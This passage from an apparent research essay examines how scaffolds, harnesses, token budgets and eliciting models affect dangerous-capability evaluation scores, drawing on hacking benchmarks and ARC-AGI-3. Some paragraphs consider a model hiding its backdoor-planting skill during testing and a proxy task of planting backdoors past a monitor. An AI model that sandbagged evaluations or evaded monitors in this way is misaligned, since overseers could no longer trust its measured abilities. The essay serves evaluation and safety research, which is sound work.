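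The limit of the target's own ability is not always clear. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model that can carry out every step of a harness's procedure may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. In that case the target does all the reasoning within each step, and the harness supplies the memory and the order of the steps. An estimate of what an attacker with the same harness could achieve should include the harness's contribution, just as it should include ability added by fine-tuning. The 51% in the invented example is therefore the right number for that estimate, but not for a claim about the target itself.

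Leaked answers also raise scores. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published repair from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. A higher score from a leaked answer, like one from training on test data, doesn't mean better elicitation.

### Does the shortfall grow as targets improve?

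One argument is that the shortfall will grow if evaluators keep the same eliciting model while the targets improve, because the eliciting model will understand less of what each new target is doing and become unable to use the best procedures. The opposite argument is that stronger targets need less help, because they plan their own work, check their own answers and understand clumsy instructions. A poor scaffold would then lower their measured performance only slightly.

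Pairing each of several eliciting models with each of several targets would distinguish between the two arguments. The invented shortfalls below, in points, show what we would expect under each argument.

| Eliciting model | Shortfall grows: older target | Shortfall grows: newer target | Shortfall shrinks: older target | Shortfall shrinks: newer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
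| Strong | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The choice of eliciting model matters more with each new target if the shortfall grows, and the two rows move apart. If the shortfall shrinks, the rows converge, and eventually almost any eliciting model will be good enough.

The closest thing to such a grid is in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, where five builders made scaffolds for two targets. The average gain was 26 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 11 for the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Relative to the human-designed scaffold, the average shortfall fell from 19 points with GPT-5.4 mini to 7 with Gemini, as the second argument predicts. But Gemini also had much less to gain, and the builders missed almost the same share of the possible improvement with both targets, 42% with GPT-5.4 mini and 39% with Gemini.

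The same experiments showed a strong correlation (*r* = 0.75) between how many questions a target got wrong unaided and how much a scaffold helped. Part of this correlation is built into the calculation, because the unaided score determines the room for improvement and researchers also subtract it to get the gain. A target that scored badly by chance would therefore appear to have a lot of room for improvement and then to gain a lot.

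Results from FlowSteer, the small builder trained with particular targets, give some support to the first argument. Training it with a model other than the target reduced its performance more when the target was stronger, although this pattern is based on only three targets.

### Evidence from fixed harnesses

Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that test models of different strengths in ready-made harnesses. The harness that suits a model worst is a rough substitute for one that a weak eliciting model might produce.

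Starace preregistered a prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks that require tools. The first scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan before carrying it out. The table gives the gap in points between the best and worst scaffold. It excludes Claude runs that a software fault spoiled.

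| Model | Easier tasks (Level 1) | Harder tasks (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap shrinks on the easier tasks as the Claude models get stronger, as Starace had predicted, but not on the harder tasks, where the strongest Claude model has the largest gap, from 56% to 84%. A plausible explanation is that Opus needs no help with easy tasks and can use a good scaffold on hard ones, while Haiku fails many hard tasks in any scaffold.

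That explanation may overstate the scaffolds' effect. The simple loop, which was Opus's worst scaffold on the harder tasks, also had different tools from the other two, including a web browser in place of a search tool. The other two shared the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which would have prevented some of the planning that is supposed to make strong models less dependent on a scaffold. GPT-5.5's small gaps also don't fit a simple rule about capability.

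*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar split with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. It compared mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, with OpenCode, a full product with many more tools. On tasks that involved repairing a reported fault, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, and it was 0.6 with the strongest DeepSeek model. On tasks that involved writing an entire program from scratch, OpenCode led by 8.8 points with the strongest Qwen model and 7.3 with the strongest DeepSeek model, while weaker models got no consistent benefit from it.

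The narrowing on fault repair could be partly chance, because it was measured on 300 tasks, and Liu and Han estimate that even a test with 445 would miss a true 5-point difference one time in five. The contrast between the two kinds of task is more convincing. Hu and colleagues suggest that fault repair follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may also have trained recent models to perform. A strong model then needs little from the harness. Writing a whole program requires much more organisation, so a bare harness limits a strong model's performance.

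Liu and Han's results show no steady trend in either direction. Claude Opus 5.5, their strongest model, varied by only 2 points between harnesses on the larger set of tasks, but it solved 93% to 95% of them, so there was little room for a difference. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. This loss coincided with answers that hit the length limit, which OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue. METR would call this a spurious failure, and a competent eliciting model could fix it. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did better than Qwen3.8-27B and scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

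A trend can also come from the way researchers measure it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses, including their own, with four small models. They then calculated the effect of the harness in several ways from the same results:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Best harness minus worst | Their harness minus its best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 65 points | 46 points |
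| 1.9 | 60 | 25 |
| 3.7 | 79 | −6 |
| 4.7 | 78 | 7 |

Wang and Huang trust neither the first measure's apparent rise with model size nor the second's apparent fall. One harness required a reply format that none of the small models could reliably produce, so it stayed near the bottom while the others improved. With the largest model, their own harness and another both got full marks on 8 of the 18 tasks, which hid any remaining difference between them. The rival in the second column also changed from one size to the next, and the 3.7-billion-parameter model came from a different family.

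A grid of eliciting models must meet the same requirements for a valid comparison. It needs tasks that the strongest target can't finish, no eliciting model that fails everywhere for an unrelated reason, and either at least two families of targets at each level of ability or a comparison within one family. The grid in *AI4AI at Test-Time* had only two targets, from different companies, and one of them scored close to full marks on some tests. It also had no eliciting model known to be weaker than its target.

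On present evidence, the shortfall probably shrinks for routine tasks that strong models can organise by themselves. There is no good reason to expect the same on long, open-ended tasks near the limit of the target's ability, which many dangerous-capability tests use. On such tasks, Starace and Hu and colleagues found that strong models could still perform much worse in a poor harness. Their studies used harnesses from experienced developers. A weak eliciting model might build a worse harness than any of these, and its harness could get worse as the tasks become harder for it to understand.

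### Why rankings can survive when thresholds don't

A shortfall that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking. Suppose three models could reach 45%, 55% and 65%, but using the same weak eliciting model lowers each score by 18 points, to 27%, 37% and 47%. The ranking and the distances between the models are still correct, but all three score below a danger threshold of 50% that two of them could exceed.

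Shortfalls can differ between models without changing their ranking, as long as a more capable model's extra shortfall is smaller than its lead in capability. A ranking can therefore be correct even when the measured rate of progress is wrong. Suppose three generations of a model could reach 40%, 60% and 80%, but the shortfall grows from 5 points to 15 and then 25. The measured scores are 35%, 45% and 55%, so progress appears half as fast as it is, and the evaluator sees the models cross the 50% threshold one generation late. If the shortfalls were instead 25, 15 and 5 points, the scores would be 15%, 45% and 75%. Progress would look faster than it is, but the evaluator would still see the crossing one generation late.

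*Coding Agents Have Converged* offers some evidence that scaffolds affect different models about equally. It fits 20 leaderboard scores, covering seven models and ten scaffolds, by treating each score as a fixed number of points for the model plus a fixed number for the scaffold. This assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on every model, and the fit explains 98.9% of the variation. But the fit has 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores and would explain about 79% of the variation even if the scores were random, so the evidence is much weaker than the 98.9% figure suggests.

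Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tested whether a small selection of tasks could predict how an agent (a model in a scaffold) would score on a whole benchmark. For agents whose scaffold had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores got much worse, explaining 65% of the variation compared with 90% in the easiest setting. This supports the idea that order is easier to recover than absolute level. It doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes, because each agent's rank already reflected its scaffold.

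*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compares how the same models rank on the same tasks under different scaffolds. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 means full agreement, was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also reports that model rankings depend on the task setting, across 66 combinations of model and harness. Each combination was run only once, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

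Rankings are least reliable when one model has had much more help than another. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B in an optimised harness and the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original one on LawBench, the test of naming criminal charges. The smaller model led by 16 points with one try per case but trailed by 4 with 64 tries. Evaluators can create the same imbalance without meaning to. Starace notes that when METR measured how long a task AI agents can complete, it spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the others. When a new model arrives, people may already have spent months improving the scaffolds for older ones.

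A shortfall that affects all tested models equally distorts comparisons with an absolute threshold more than comparisons between models, because the threshold usually comes from outside the test. In the example safety case for cyberattacks, the evaluators base the threshold on the scores of people at apprentice level. A weak eliciting model lowers the target's score but not the apprentices' scores. If the evaluators instead compared the new model with an older one, using the same eliciting model for both, an equal shortfall would cancel out. If the shortfall grew with the target's ability, the gap between the two models would look smaller than it is.

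## Evidence from cyber, AI-research and reasoning tests

In several evaluations, a second team repeated the tests and got a far higher score, sometimes from the same model. These cases show how large elicitation shortfalls have been in practice. People did most of the eliciting, so the relevance of these cases to weak eliciting models depends on what the first team missed and whether a weak model would have missed it too.

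### Hacking tests that other people repeated

InterCode-CTF has 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag exercises. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the first evaluation, and Gemini 1.0 later solved 24 of the 81 that Google DeepMind gave it. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) then reported solving 81 of 85. The researchers, from Palisade Research, left out the other 15, mostly because those exercises depended on websites that no longer worked.

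These scores come from different models, but Turtayev and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in both the original agent design and their own. It solved 43 of the 85 exercises in the original design, with ten attempts at each, and 79 in the new one, with five attempts at each. The original design therefore missed at least 36 exercises (42% of the set) that the same model could solve.

Most of the changes were simple. The agent could see everything it had done instead of its last five steps, it had 30 turns instead of 10, and its computer had the programs it kept trying to run. When the researchers undid parts of the scaffold one at a time, restoring the original way of reading the model's commands caused the largest loss, 8 exercises. METR would call most of these problems spurious failures. An eliciting model would not need to know how to hack to notice that a program was missing, or that the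 agent had found the answer but run out of turns before submitting it. Even a fairly weak model might have recovered much of this shortfall, which the first evaluators had missed.

Some answers may have leaked into the models' training data. A stuck agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different exercise. Leaked answers would have helped GPT-4o in both designs, so they can't easily explain a difference of 36 exercises, although an agent with more turns has more chances to guess.

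In March 2025, Palisade tried having outsiders do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two public hacking competitions that AI agents entered alongside human teams. The first had 20 challenges and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade had set the difficulty so that one of its own agents would solve about half, judging by that agent's results on older challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the other six agents solved 19. Of those four, one had taken its designer 17 hours, another had taken its team about 500 hours, and a third was Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, with only a prompt about this kind of competition added. The challenges were too easy to show whether the extra work had helped.

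The second competition had 62 challenges, and few teams came close to finishing them. The 500-hour agent solved 20, which put it in the top 10% of entrants, while Palisade's version of Claude Code solved only 5. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its harness to do. That left roughly 21 challenges within Claude Code's reach, and it solved 24% of those, compared with the 500-hour agent's 32% overall. Much of the gap may come from this omission. An eliciting model could probably have spotted the problem in the transcripts, but couldn't have fixed it if the evaluator had let it edit only the prompt.

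Competitions like these compare whole agents, so some of the differences may come from the models inside them. The results also depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, and none of them took part. The 500-hour team, from another startup, had contacted Palisade uninvited.

### A target that improves its own results

In Palisade's work, people redesigned the agents. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, had the target model do it instead. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, and allowed no help from a stronger model or from outside information. The budget was eight processor hours on an H100, which cost less than $36. They tried five ways of spending it:

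- making more attempts at each exercise;
- taking more turns within an attempt;
- having the model rewrite its prompt after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts at 54 development exercises;
- having the model redesign its workflow, with its score on those exercises as the only feedback.

On 36 other InterCode exercises, the model's first-try success rate started at 58%. Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the rate to above 81%, which is about 8 more exercises solved.

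Part of that gain comes from a change in scoring. The 58% is for a single attempt, while the higher figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. But rewriting the prompt also did better than repeating the attempt, so the model was learning something from its failures. This required restarting each exercise from the same position, whereas an attacker facing a live system may get only one try.

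The last two methods prepare the model before its first attempt, and their benefits were less clear. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful attempts improved results on new exercises, but longer training made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less. The workflow search found designs that beat the original, but their scores varied widely. Wei and colleagues plotted the score of the best design found so far, so some of that improvement may be selection error.

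The only model that did any eliciting in this study was the target itself. The results show that a model can get itself to solve exercises it first fails, provided that a program confirms each success. They don't show what a weaker model could elicit. The study also shows that some published scores were obtained with little elicitation. Wei and colleagues list seven earlier evaluations, none of which let the model revise its prompt or workflow or train on its own successes. Two of the seven are system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini counted success over 12 attempts, and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet counted it over 30.

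### Running out of tokens

An evaluator can also miss a capability by stopping the target too soon. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests run with the company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, on each attempt at a hacking task. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the models'.

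AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can do with an 80% success rate. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the tasks are the same as in AISI's earlier estimates, because AISI put the longest of those at 12 hours.

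Newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This is evidence that elicitation falls further short as target models improve, at least when the evaluator keeps the token limit fixed. A low limit therefore makes progress look slower than it is.

AISI's technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger inference budgets than evaluators normally use. The gains varied a lot between tests. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the largest usual budget where evaluators use several.

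| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

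The gains on the two software tests are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets on them. AISI found a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems.

AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. HealthBench fits this explanation, because a model can't easily tell whether its medical advice was good. Humanity's Last Exam fits less well, because the models gained 12 points without any tools. In half of the runs, the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct. The gain was 15.5 points in those runs and 8.3 in the others. In both sets of runs, a question counted as solved if any answer in the run was right, so part of the gain comes from repeated guessing.

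Grading errors could add to the apparent benefit. GPT-4o mini compared the answers with the answer key, and a model often needed a dozen submissions to get most of the benefit. If the grader wrongly accepted even 1% of incorrect answers, a model that submitted thirteen wrong answers would have a 12% chance of passing. The hacking tasks don't have this problem because programs scored them. Telling the model whether it succeeded is also more realistic in those tasks, because an attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked.

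People wrote the simple scaffold in these experiments, and the target model only helped by summarising its own history when that became too long. McFadyen and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on what elicitation could achieve, but a weak eliciting model did not cause the shortfall. Large token budgets would, however, make an eliciting model's work harder to afford. An average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so running the paper's 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,550, and comparing twenty scaffolds would cost $71,000. An evaluator might save money by letting the eliciting model tune the scaffold on a small budget, but the best scaffold at 2.5 million tokens may not be the best at 50 million.

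### What the harness lets a model remember

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, provides the most striking recent example of how much a harness can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort:

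| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% with the standard harness to 99.9% when it could use its provider's memory features, and the better run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With those features, Astra scored far above the low sixties even with no reasoning effort. An evaluator who had only the standard harness would have seen the score rise with reasoning effort and then begin to level off in the low sixties, which would have looked like the model's limit.

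Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter solves any part of the games, so this gain counts as elicitation. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies on the same terms. The higher score is the relevant one for an inability argument, since an attacker with access to the model could turn on the same features.

OpenAI's staff had found the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they read the model's attempts and saw that it reasoned at length before every move. The harness was deleting its private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public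 games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's output to about a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show the same pattern.

An automated eliciting model might have found this fix without being able to play the games. The features are documented, and TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that any developer can use them. But an outside eliciting model, like ARC Prize, couldn't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it would have to guess from slow play that the target was forgetting its plans. OpenAI's staff also knew that they had trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning available. Knowing how the target works may have mattered more here than general ability, so a weaker model from OpenAI could have an advantage over a stronger one from elsewhere.

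Other harnesses for these games are harder to judge. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built map readers, planners and search programs for each game. The target model therefore built part of its own scaffold, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. That gain is elicitation only to the extent that the solutions came from Opus 5 rather than from Nvidia's code.

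### When commercial scaffolds made no difference

METR got a very different result when it tested whether commercial coding agents would beat its own scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the two agents with METR's ReAct and Triframe scaffolds on its time-horizon tasks. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Triframe has the model propose several actions, rates them and carries out the best. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than METR has put into its scaffolds, and have optimised the agents for their own models.

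METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, so Triframe looked better, but the difference could be due to chance. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its estimated time horizon.

Skilled human developers built all four scaffolds, so METR was comparing good scaffolds with one another. Before drawing its conclusion, METR looked for technical faults and rescored correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of its own two seemed to suit the model better. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who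 check in on the work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering to do more, although no user was present. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve results in the commercial scaffolds.

Other comparisons have found larger differences. On the AI-research test PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored more than twice as high in OpenAI's scaffold as in an open-source one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found tentative evidence that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark can outperform a general one in which the model acts only by writing Python.

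METR's result fits with the large gains in hacking and puzzle tests if most of a scaffold's value comes from removing obstacles. The first InterCode agent could see only its recent steps and had few turns, Palisade's version of Claude Code couldn't work with other machines, and ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the model's reasoning. METR's scaffolds presumably had no faults that serious, so a more elaborate design had less to fix. If so, a weak eliciting model could do reasonably well by avoiding a few serious mistakes. That is less likely on long, open-ended tasks such as writing a whole program, where Hu and colleagues found that strong models still benefited from a fuller harness.

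### Where weaker models and weaker users appear

Few published tests compare a weaker eliciting model with a stronger one on the same frontier target, and none of these evaluations did. Turtayev and colleagues came closest. In their best agent, o1-preview wrote the plan and GPT-4o carried it out, and the agent solved 81 exercises. It solved 79 when GPT-4o also wrote the plan, and 71 when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o for everything except the plan. The planner's skill therefore seems to have mattered less than the skill of the model doing the hacking. But even the weaker planner was as capable as the target, and the exercises were easy enough that the agent solved 78 without any plan.

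Some evidence about weak elicitation of a capable model comes from people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied players who used AI assistance at a live event and found that poor prompts and too little context, rather than the model's reasoning, often limited how many challenges they solved. A weak eliciting model could make the same mistakes, although it could also read every log and try far more prompts than a person can during a competition.

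Developers already use older models to check for some kinds of shortfall. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes an example from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. The sample covered the final model, two partly trained versions and one trained only to be helpful. Sonnet graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and anything else that seemed unusual. It was diagnosing failures, which is part of an eliciting model's job, but it wasn't trying to improve the scores. A check like this could catch a target that openly declines to try, but it would be much less likely to catch one that tried hard and failed because its harness had deleted its notes.

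## Correcting for weak elicitation in safety arguments

A score of 42% shows only that one eliciting model, with one budget, got the target to 42%. To argue that the target is safe because it lacks a capability, a developer also has to claim either that the elicitation was at least as good as anything a specified adversary could manage, or that it brought out at least as much as the target could show on its own once deployed. A weak eliciting model can undermine either claim.

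The claim about an adversary depends on labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more of both than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, so if the team fails, the terrorists would probably fail too. But the open-source community as a whole may later find better methods than the team did. AISI therefore describes a testing schedule that includes new tests when outside research lets users elicit new capabilities. Retesting works only while the developer controls the weights and can still restrict access.

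Attackers can also automate elicitation. If the evaluator elicits with last year's model and the attacker uses the target model itself, the attacker has the better eliciting model from the first day, and may get an even better one with the next release.

The claim about deployment concerns a target that might do something in use that it didn't do in the test. For example, it might hide its skill at planting backdoors until it works on important code. No outsider has to elicit the skill in that case, but the evaluator still has to get the target to perform as well in the test as it would on that code.

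### From proxy task to estimate

In both cases, the developer makes the argument by building a proxy task, eliciting the target's best performance on it, and extrapolating to the real risk. For example, a developer might want to know how many backdoors a model could slip into the company's code each month. The proxy task is a set of programming problems in which the model tries to plant a backdoor without a monitor noticing. The evaluators elicit the best attacks they can, then use the success rate to estimate what would happen in real work.

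If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and will make 2,000 changes a month, the estimate is two backdoors a month. With a better eliciting model, it might succeed once in 100 attempts, which would mean 20 a month. Cautious statistics can't correct the extrapolation, because the rate it starts from would be ten times too low.

It is also hard to certify that the elicitation was good enough. METR's 2024 guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the target's performance dramatically. An evaluator could truthfully sign that declaration after a weak eliciting model stopped finding improvements. METR wanted other people to check the declaration afterwards, ideally by having a second team try to improve the score.

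Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the target at the score a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. It cites a case in which tools and step-by-step reasoning, among other changes, raised performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times. It considers putting in more "quality-weighted" effort than an attacker would, but calls this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and leaves the right amount as an open question.

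That objection is reasonable when effort means expensive human labour. Automated effort is cheaper, but weighting it by quality matters much more, because ten thousand prompts from a model that never tries the right idea are worth very little.

### Adding a safety margin

The easiest correction is to assume that the new target's score is too low and add a margin before comparing it with the danger threshold. The evaluator chooses a pessimistic margin based on past score gains from better elicitation.

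METR tried to measure a suitable margin in 2024, using models now several generations old. It tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agents on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as repairing a server or building a simple web service. In the same basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 scored 5%, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, scored 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and had the agent propose eight actions at every step, from which a model trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings chose one. With these changes, the score rose to 38%.

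This suggested that OpenAI's own training had already brought out most of the capability that was easy to elicit, and that METR's extra work added only about 8 points. But each score was uncertain by 6 points either way. If the errors were independent, the true gain could have been from zero to about 16 points. METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

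Later cases show that an 8-point margin could be far too small. Palisade's redesigned agent raised GPT-4o's score on the InterCode hacking exercises by 42 points, and better memory features raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37. METR had also found that two open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own basic agent with the same model, so an eliciting model that builds a poor scaffold could start well below the level from which METR measured its 8 points.

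A margin in percentage points is especially unreliable for long tasks. If an exercise has ten steps and the target model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes 11% of its attempts. If better elicitation raises that rate to 95%, it finishes 60%, so a gain of 15 points on each step adds almost 50 points to the completion rate.

An evaluator could choose a margin large enough to cover such cases, but that margin would block many harmless models. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 40 points, every model that scores above 10% fails. A margin measured on older targets with the same weak eliciting model will also leave out whatever the eliciting model always misses.

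### Using several eliciting models

An evaluator can also try to reduce the shortfall by giving several eliciting models the same target, tuning tasks and budget. The evaluator then tests the best procedure, or the plain prompt if nothing beats it, on held-out tasks. Running three eliciting models costs about three times as much as running one, although the final test uses only the selected procedure or prompt.

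How much this helps depends on whether the models miss the same things. Suppose each has a 40% chance of missing the change that matters. If their misses are independent, all three miss it only 6.4% of the time. But if three quarters of that 40% comes from changes that none of the three would ever propose, all three miss it about 30% of the time, so using three models instead of one removes only about a quarter of the risk.

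Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which suggests that the second case may be closer to the truth. Choosing models from different developers is a start, but varying what the models can see and do may help more. For instance, one model could edit only the prompt, another could rewrite the harness, and a third could read the target's documentation.

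Picking the best elicitation procedure is also harder without known answers. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to steer models on tasks that people can't supervise. They hoped that ensembling, or combining several predictions, would make the methods more robust. Ensembling sometimes did better than other approaches, but no technique performed reliably on all three test problems. An evaluator who has no program or answer key for picking the best procedure shouldn't assume that a vote among eliciting models will identify it.

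### Comparing with human experts

Human experts can measure part of the shortfall directly. The evaluator draws a random sample of the test tasks and gives the experts the same target model, without showing them what the eliciting model built. The experts tune on separate tasks and then run the target on the sample. The difference between their score and the automated score estimates how much the eliciting model missed.

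The estimate is rough unless the sample is large. Suppose the target solves 12 of 30 tasks with the eliciting model's scaffold and 18 with the experts' scaffold, a difference of 20 percentage points. If 8 tasks were solved only with the experts' scaffold and 2 only with the eliciting model's, the usual 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point to 39. The evaluator then knows that the eliciting model probably missed something, but not whether to correct by 5 points or 35. With 120 tasks and the same proportions, the interval narrows to between about 10 and 30 points.

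Expert time is the main expense, since an evaluator would need specialists for each area of risk. The evaluator could measure the shortfall for one model and apply the same correction to its successors, but that correction would be too small if the shortfall grows with the target's ability.

Experts can also fail to elicit a model's full ability, as the first InterCode evaluators did. They may design a scaffold around how they would do the task themselves, which may not suit a model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A scaffold that allowed only as many checks as a person would want could make a model look much less capable than it is. The experts' result is therefore another lower bound on the model's ability, but a useful one, because its errors probably differ from the eliciting model's.

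### When the curve levels off

A more ambitious correction is to vary the skill of the eliciting model. The evaluator ranks several eliciting models by how well they revise prompts or scaffolds, then runs each at several budgets. If the target's score on held-out tasks rises with each better eliciting model, even the best one has probably not elicited the target's full capability. If the score stops rising, the developer can argue that a still better eliciting model would add little.

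Running five eliciting models at four budgets, with three repeats to average out luck, takes 60 searches. These would cost $1,200 at the $20 per search that Yang and colleagues allowed, but more than $4 million at the $71,000 estimated earlier for comparing twenty scaffolds on AISI's hacking tasks.

A rising curve is good evidence that the current score is too low, but a flat one is much harder to interpret. The target model may have reached its limit, or all the eliciting models may be missing the same thing. For example, the apparent plateau at 74% in Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' experiments was not GPT-4.1's limit, since the same eliciting models raised its score by about 10 points when they used another search method.

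Plots of performance against token budget can mislead in the same way. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, while AISI found that newer models kept solving more hacking tasks as the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. METR's plateau applied to its own agents and tasks, and didn't show where later models would level off.

The curve can also be flat at the bottom. If a task needs chemistry knowledge that none of the eliciting models has, even the strongest may add nothing. The curve would start to rise only with a model more skilled than any in the series.

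The strength of a flat curve as evidence that a target is exhausted depends on how often a target with capability left to elicit also produces one. Suppose there is an even chance that the target is exhausted, and an exhausted target gives a flat curve 90% of the time. If a target with capability left also gives one 30% of the time, because the eliciting models share blind spots, a flat curve raises the chance of exhaustion from 50% to 75%. If a more varied set of eliciting models cuts the 30% to 10%, the chance rises to 90%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often frontier targets with capability left produce flat curves.

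An evaluator could estimate how well the eliciting models find and repair faults by planting some. Starting with a harness that works well, the evaluator deletes the target's notes, removes a program it needs or cuts off its longest answers, then checks which faults the eliciting models repair. If they repair nine out of ten, a flat curve is stronger evidence than if they repair three. The test covers only faults that a person thought of, so it is weak evidence about what expertise the eliciting models lack.

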